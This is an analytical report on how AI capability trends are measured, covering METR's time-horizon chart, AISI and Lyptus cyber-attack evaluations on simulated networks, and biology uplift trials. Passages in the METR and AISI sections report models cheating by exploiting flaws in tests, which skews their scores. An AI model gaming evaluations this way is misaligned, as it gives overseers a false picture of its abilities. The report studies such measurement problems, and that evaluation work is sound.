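For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Older models did worse on the new set and newer ones did better, which made the trend line steeper. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though no new model had appeared. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but that is a weaker check than it looks because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

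METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which had a smaller effect. On identical tasks, the switch changed the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and for GPT-4o from 9.2 minutes to 6. Some of the difference is chance, although GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, did significantly better on the old software.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a standard technique that limits extreme parameter values so that noise does not dominate a fit. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the newest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and that of a model from two years earlier did not change, the doubling time would rise only from 89 days to about 93.

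By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To measure a model's capability, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concluded, correctly given those numbers, that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

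*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on anyway, so a company could get a flattering score without cheating.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the task set in their November update, TH2, so that METR could measure the newest models again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

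A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than the 89 days version 1.1 gives since 2024 but faster than the 131 days it gives since 2023. Comparing these figures doesn't show whether progress has slowed or accelerated, because the tasks are different and the starting date of a fit can affect the result as much as changes in the models. The 3.6-month figure does affect the forecast. METR originally extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, in 2030. That is just over two doublings from 40 hours. If Astra reached 40 hours on its release in September 2026 and the reported rate holds, AI would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027.

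### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three time horizons from the same runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

One scoring decision makes the largest figure at least 24 times the smallest. That gap equals about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

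Cheating has such a large effect because few tasks are hard enough to challenge a model like this, and the curve has to extend beyond them. Suppose the curve is as steep as Opus 4.5's and the model passes 40% of 30-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then about 15 hours. If a more lenient scoring rule raises the pass rate to 60%, the horizon becomes 60 hours, which is longer than any task in the set. The same 20-point change among one-hour tasks would change the horizon far less, because plenty of longer tasks would constrain the curve.

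No scoring rule is obviously correct. Counting every cheating run as a failure understates a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the run leaves a sample of tasks that happened to be hard to cheat on. For a claim about what the model can do, counting cheating as failure seems safest because every success counted is real, but it makes 11.3 hours a lower limit rather than a best guess. Other models will raise the same problem. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. As models get better at finding flaws in tests, more of each result will depend on those reviewers.

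### Whose working time?

All of these figures depend on how long people took, and METR did not time many people. This is the main objection in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. The original study used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, on the 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. The attempts came from engineers whom METR had recruited largely through its employees' professional networks. Witkin calls the sample small and biased, and thinks it cannot support claims about software engineers in general.

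He also objects that METR paid these people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. The bonuses weaken this objection. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on it, and whoever finished fastest got a bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone who works an extra hour earns one more hour's pay but risks losing a bonus worth four hours' pay. Someone with no hope of finishing first would still earn more by working slowly.

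METR concedes much of this. The January 2026 note says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's sample, and that other reasonable ways of treating the human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the task times about 25% longer. METR also warns that its participants lacked prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so people who already knew the project would need less time. But the note treats the doubling time as the important result and argues that errors in the human times hardly affect it.

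His claim is arithmetically correct if the timings are off by the same factor for every task. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical engineer would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the claim on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, whereas ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation, including the failed attempts, the tasks that only a few people tried and the tasks on which nobody succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people in METR's sample were systematically too fast or too slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of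 2.3. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task probably takes longer than five hours if someone gives up on it after five hours. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Leaving them out makes the published horizons too short, while Witkin's slow workers would make them too long.

None of this rules out an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. The January note cites a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that most of the long tasks have no measured human times. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

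Such an error would have little effect on the trend over the chart's whole history. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so getting the long end wrong by a factor of two changes the doubling time by less than a tenth. The error matters much more over a short recent period. In version 1.1, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. If tasks near the upper figure really take people half as long as METR estimates, the doubling time was 6.4 months. If they take twice as long, it was 2.6 months. The acceleration since 2024, on which the more alarming forecasts depend, therefore rests partly on how accurately METR estimated the length of tasks it never timed.

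### Between two minutes and thirty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount, so that going from two minutes to four adds exactly as much difficulty as going from two hours to four. Even perfect measurements of human times would not show whether this assumption is true.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption. They took METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems and replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a function $f$ that may bend, as long as it never falls:

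$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

$\alpha$ is the ability of a particular system, while $\beta$ and $f$ are the same for all systems. A more elaborate version borrows from item-response theory, the statistics behind school examinations, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. This version gives each task its own difficulty, which human time predicts only roughly. To compare the approaches, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted each model to the remaining families and predicted the missing results. Both of their models outperformed the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

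The function $f$ was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. For an AI system, a task that takes a person half an hour is therefore hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. A system that can do the shorter task can usually do the longer one too, so a small gain in ability can raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain. By Lee's figures, leading models crossed most of the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes.

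Despite this, METR's chart still seems to be a good picture of growing ability, with slightly wrong labels in minutes on part of its axis. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores $\alpha$ and rescaled them, the points landed almost exactly on METR's published horizons, closer than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption had smoothed over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

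Their result is more of a problem for forecasts. The trend argument depends on the unit keeping the same meaning as the values rise, and here its meaning changed in the middle of the range, where data are plentiful. Nobody knows the shape of $f$ for tasks of a week or a month. If $f$ has another flat stretch there, horizons will rise across it so quickly that it looks like an explosion in capability. A steep stretch would make horizons stall even while the systems kept improving.

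### Clean tasks

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks resemble the work that people care about, but Witkin disagrees. He points out that the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people. He also notes that METR itself admits that resources are rarely limited, that a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and that the environment changes only when the system changes it. When METR split its tasks by their messiness scores, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

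His point about the level is fair. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The January note adds that this problem is hard to avoid through task design. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training, so AI companies train their models extensively on the kinds of tasks METR can use. But the 30% figure measures only the level of performance, for models from early 2025 or before. It doesn't show whether performance on messy work is improving more slowly than on clean tasks.

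Witkin also objects that the tasks may be contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. About a third of the HCAST tasks have published solutions. Of the 46 task families in METR's original set, Witkin could identify 35. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. The January note does not address this. Memorised answers would inflate the level. They would also inflate the slope if newer models had memorised more of them, which is plausible because material on the internet has had more time to enter later training data. TH2's new tasks should help for as long as they stay private.

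Witkin goes too far in concluding from all this that METR's graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger anyone. Successive models have improved steadily on METR's measure, through changes of task set and several statistical methods, so it is tracking something real about software work. It is much less clear how far the result applies beyond software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, whereas horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly.

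In some fields, human time is barely usable as a unit of AI capability. It predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks. OpenAI found no relation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although expensive jobs should take longer. METR's author says he still doesn't know why. Measuring a time horizon for a dangerous skill such as cyberattack therefore requires timing people on that skill and checking that the tasks that take them longer are also harder for AI.

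## How fast is AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks growing?

AISI and Lyptus, a small research group, have both measured time horizons for hacking. Security professionals helped establish how long each task takes a person. The latest doubling times are 4.7 months for AISI and 5.7 months for Lyptus. AISI also has models attack simulated company networks, where progress during 2026 looks more abrupt than either figure suggests.

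AISI's simplest measure sorts tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. DSIT, the government department responsible for AISI, reported in its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires ten years of experience, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. We can't extrapolate far from these figures because we don't know how large the step from apprentice to expert is, or what comes after expert. Measuring time horizons at least puts all the tasks on one scale.

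### AISI's 80% horizon

AISI calculates its horizon from a set of tasks it calls its narrow suite. In each task, the model must find and exploit a security weakness in a self-contained system. Each task tests a particular skill, such as attacking websites or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that staff timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI then fits a logistic curve, as METR does, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

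In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Both estimates rest on only a few models. Leaving out any one model gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so that estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but this check can't detect a problem with the tasks themselves.

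AISI then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both models were well above the two trend lines. In May 2026 AISI said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

One reason is that both models were close to the suite's ceiling. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more (the longest takes 12), and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the 2.5-million-token cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

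A fitted curve gives a finite horizon only if the model fails some tasks. Suppose a model never fails, and its curve is as steep as the one METR's figures imply for Opus 4.5. A 50% horizon of 200 hours would predict 84% success on 12-hour tasks, and a horizon of 2,000 hours would predict 95%. The longer the horizon, the closer the prediction is to the model's perfect record, so the best fit is an infinite horizon. When AISI removed the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. With the cap, the models failed often enough for AISI to fit a curve, though the upper error bars for the two newest models were very wide.

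Some of the failures used to measure the time horizon come from the limit on tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 each time the time a person needs for the task doubles, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A new model can therefore have a longer horizon under the cap just because it uses fewer tokens, even if its predecessor could carry out all the same attacks with a larger token budget.

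Evaluators also need to check how models got near-perfect scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What a bigger budget changes

Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased AISI's estimate from 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at its February rate. The 14 hours is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite is that long, and is best read as "longer than the longest task". AISI used a penalised fit, which limits extreme values when data are thin.

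Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released in the year before AISI's analysis. If the whole trend steepened by that much, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to just under three.

The slope changes because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular on models from November 2025 and earlier. The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

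The larger token budget is the better measure of how dangerous a model is. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost AISI around $10 and no run cost more than $60, so a serious attacker would hardly stop at 2.5 million tokens to save money. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low budgets are still informative about people with few resources, but at these prices the difference in budget matters mainly for attackers who want to hit a great many targets. The main advantage of the low cap is that it lets AISI compare new models with old ones under the same conditions.

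A larger budget may raise a model's score by revealing more skill or just by giving it time to finish. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break cryptographic algorithms, reran Anthropic's Mythos 5 with sixteen hours per task instead of two. In the first of two tiers, the model's successes rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. In the second, 57 tasks went from failure to success and 12 went from success to failure. The paper attributes those 12 to chance, because the model had only one attempt at each task. Some of the 57 must be luck too, so the net gain of 45 is a fairer figure. The paper concludes that the extra hours gave the model time to build and run attacks but did not make it better at finding them.

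Forecasters should distinguish gains in the model's skill from gains due to bigger budgets, even though the difference doesn't matter to a victim. Developers can improve a model's skill again without raising the cost of each attack, but an attacker who relies on bigger budgets has to pay for each further increase in task length.

### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research, working independently of AISI, applied METR's method to hacking. Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, describes it as a not-for-profit group in Australia that grew out of his move into AI safety. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports that the study drew on seven cyber benchmarks and covered models from GPT-2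 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. Over that period, the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds to about three hours.

| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Narrow suite of self-contained exercises, up to 12 hours long | 291 tasks |
| Human times | Experts timed on over a third of tasks; expert estimates for the rest | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals |
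| Token budget | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Period | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 2019 to early 2026, and 2024 onwards |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months (8 in the November 2025 estimate) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| Effect of more tokens | About 2 hours to 14 at the frontier, with 50 million | 3.1 hours to 10.5 for GPT-5.3 Codex, with 10 million |

The choice of period probably explains more of the gap than anything else in the table. Lyptus's two doubling times differ by four months, even though they come from the same tasks and method. AISI starts its fit in late 2024, so it leaves out most of a year that Lyptus includes. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, Lyptus would find a longer doubling time for that reason alone.

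The token budgets are too similar to matter much. The different success rates make Lyptus's horizons longer than AISI's but probably don't affect the slope, since AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. The difference in tasks could affect the slope in either direction. Lyptus drew on public benchmarks, whereas AISI keeps its tasks private, so models are more likely to have seen Lyptus's answers in training. But if newer models had memorised more of those answers, Lyptus's doubling time would be too short, so memorisation wouldn't explain why it is longer than AISI's.

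Over two years, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 34, and one of 5.7 months multiplies it by about 19. These results differ by less than one doubling, and AISI's own estimate changed by more than that between November and February, so the two studies agree about as closely as could be expected. Both suggest that the horizon doubled roughly every five months up to early 2026 on small token budgets. Neither estimate includes Mythos Preview or anything later.

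The levels are much less consistent, even between studies by the same person. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters recalls that his first study, in June 2025, found a doubling time of about 5 months and a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models. About eight months later, Lyptus's horizon was 31 times as long, although at the growth rate from either study it should only have roughly tripled. Most of the difference must therefore come from the instrument. The first study gave each model a single attempt, and Peters thought the human times used in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) might be a large part of why his horizons were so far below METR's. A line drawn between the two results would give a doubling time of less than two months, which neither study supports.

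With the larger budget, Lyptus's estimate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equal to ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. This may overstate the effect of the extra tokens. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt at tasks it had failed through bad luck while keeping its lucky successes, and the 10.5 hours reflects that extra attempt as well as the extra tokens. AISI's comparison avoids this problem by scoring runs at successive cut-offs.

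### From short tasks to simulated networks

A model that can complete separate hacking tasks can't necessarily combine them into a full attack. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and security weaknesses. The model has to explore the network, decide where to go next, remember what it learned on earlier machines, and recover when something doesn't work. The narrow suite tests little of this, because each task starts afresh.

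Small failure rates also compound over a long attack. A model that completes each step 96% of the time and cannot retry would finish a 32-step attack only 27% of the time, though it would score about 96% on the same steps tested separately.

The Last Ones is a cyber range of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

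By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could fairly easily produce a difference between three successes and six, though the first completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable. A chart that plots models by name and release date would not show improvement between checkpoints of the same model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

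These networks lacked security features such as active defenders and defensive software. Setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the models started with network access. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it was inside. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

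### Zero Energy

AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

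OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved a cybersecurity simulation the first time AISI used it, according to results AISI published on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

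GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took about five hours, which is the figure headlines reported. The median run used 29 times the 2.5 million token budget behind AISI's published doubling times. An evaluator who had kept to that budget would very probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete the range.

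Going from no successes to a perfect record is alarming, but it doesn't give a growth rate. GPT-5.6 Sol may have fallen just short or come nowhere close, and the Astra models might have succeeded on a much harder network. Cost and time are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Its successor had the same success rate but was almost three times as fast and cost 61% less. Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is worth an attacker's money, and this measure can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

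AISI attached a long list of caveats, which Help Net Security summarises:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop the models from helping with an attack.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched it or responded.
- One of Windows's built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
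- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials.

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' performance on this network, because better tools, larger budgets or a human guide might improve it. It doesn't hold for real companies, which may be harder or easier targets than Zero Energy depending on whether they have a competent security team. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same undefended network with the same setup error and still failed every time.

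Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. This seems right, since many networks are less well protected than Zero Energy.

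Neither the ranges nor the short tasks measure how much AI helps defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* criticises attack-only tests for this omission. We therefore know that attackers' tools have improved quickly, but not how much of that advantage defenders have offset. RAND's tests with human participants also suggest that beginners can now use publicly available AI agents to carry out some attacks they could not manage with the chatbots of 2025. AISI did not measure how much AI helps beginners on Zero Energy.

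Test builders are also struggling to keep up. At AISI's February rate, the cyber horizon more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy, so a range just out of reach when its designers start work may well be too easy by the time they finish. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026 and progress was still faster than forecast. AISI's next version of the range will have two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

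### How long defenders have

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Defenders can therefore use the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones to estimate how long they have before today's most advanced AI hacking skills become available without restrictions. AISI estimates this lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. This method has an advantage over time horizons because it doesn't depend on how long the tasks take people.

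The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on which tasks AISI uses. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on GLM-5.2, which had come out in June and was then the best open-weight model for hacking. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February, so it lagged by four months. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it lagged by about seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, also did relatively worse on the range. It came out five months after Opus 4.5 and matched it on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro and had not led the field.

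The difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag matters to a government planning its defences. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would arrive in January 2027 with a four-month lag, or in April with a seven-month lag. An organisation that has to replace old equipment could do a lot with three extra months. The length of the lag also affects the gap in ability. At AISI's February growth rate, the best closed models would have a horizon 1.8 times as long as that of the best open-weight models if they were four months ahead, and 2.8 times as long if they were seven months ahead.

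AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from a few ranges instead of 70 short tasks. The four-month figure also held up when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each. Both figures may be right, though, because they describe different threats. A skilled criminal who plans the attack and gives the model one job at a time needs only the abilities that short tasks measure, so the four-month lag applies. Someone who wants the model to run the whole attack alone will have to wait longer. How much longer is hard to judge, because AISI cannot tell whether an open model stalls on a range because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job.

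Either kind of attacker would save money. On The Last Ones, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although the extra runs help only if the model doesn't get stuck in the same place each time.

Open-weight models were catching up when AISI did this comparison. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months, based on an earlier model called GLM-5. Its estimate of the recent doubling time is also 5.7 months, which puts open models one doubling behind. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't predict whether open developers will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In December, Haigh cited a lag of four to six months and expected open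 models to reach Astra's hacking level during 2027. He advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

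## What do knowledge tests and laboratory trials say about biological risk?

A hacking test can cover a whole attack, because the attack takes place on computers. Making a biological weapon requires people to do laboratory work, and no responsible evaluator would have anyone attempt the complete job, so evaluators measure parts of it. They compare models' answers to questions with experts' answers, grade the laboratory plans that models write, or test whether beginners get further in a laboratory with AI than without it. AI now beats most experts on the questions, but in the largest published laboratory trial it did not clearly change how many beginners finished.

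### Scores, percentiles and ratios

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio. It tests whether someone can work out why an experiment went wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. Evaluators often report a model's rank among experts instead of its score. METR (2026) says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

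The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that it measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. VCT scores are also not always comparable. The Beam developers used a version with 279 questions and dropped the 172 that need images, leaving 107, whereas Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions.

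AISI also grades laboratory plans (protocols) written by AI models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, a language model marks each plan out of ten. A mark below five means that the plan lacks something essential and would not work. AISI checked the marking by having some of the plans tried in a laboratory. Models began to write feasible plans in late 2024.

A trial with human participants yields an uplift ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

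None of these measures gives a doubling time. Percentages, percentiles and marks out of ten all have a maximum. On AISI's private biology questions, people with PhDs averaged 38%, and the best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%, so their score cannot double. Uplift ratios are also limited by how many people succeed without AI. If 20% do, the ratio cannot exceed 5. Researchers would also need several comparable trials to get a trend from uplift ratios. The one large trial so far took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.

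### Five successes against four

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, ran that trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructors or written methods. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

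The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

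The AI group was slightly less successful, but a difference of one person is too small to show that AI hurt. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38. The interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI multiplying it by 2.6. It also includes the ratio of 2.1 that the team designed the trial to detect, based on expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people finished than the team expected, which left the trial with little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have found a significant effect only about 36% of the time. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore leaves open whether AI helped.

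Results for single tasks are less noisy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people completed all three tasks that one or two lucky ones could swing the result. Many more people succeeded at cell culture (growing cells), with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

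Hong and colleagues also combined all five of the trial's tasks (the three core ones and two supporting ones) in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85%. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. Analyses added afterwards deserve some suspicion, since they give researchers more freedom to find an effect, but other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because someone who gets ahead early still counts as ahead at later steps.

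In the model's estimate, AI multiplies the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying three factors of 1.4 would overstate this as nearly triple. The gains were uneven, and people with AI were slightly less likely to finish assembling DNA, a step they had to complete to pass the sequence.

So "no significant difference" and "some uplift" are both fair descriptions of these data. The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help with individual tasks, but their effect on the whole sequence is still largely unknown.

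### Why the help was modest

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by watching and practising and can't easily write down. This explanation has some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people with access to AI lost confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks.

But the models also gave bad advice. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which found that models were frequently wrong, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. AI helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on practical skill. DNA assembly required the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong. AISI likewise found in 2025 that models struggled to design DNA from start to finish. This matters when using the trial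 to judge later models, because developers can correct wrong answers about DNA much more easily than they can give a beginner practical skill.

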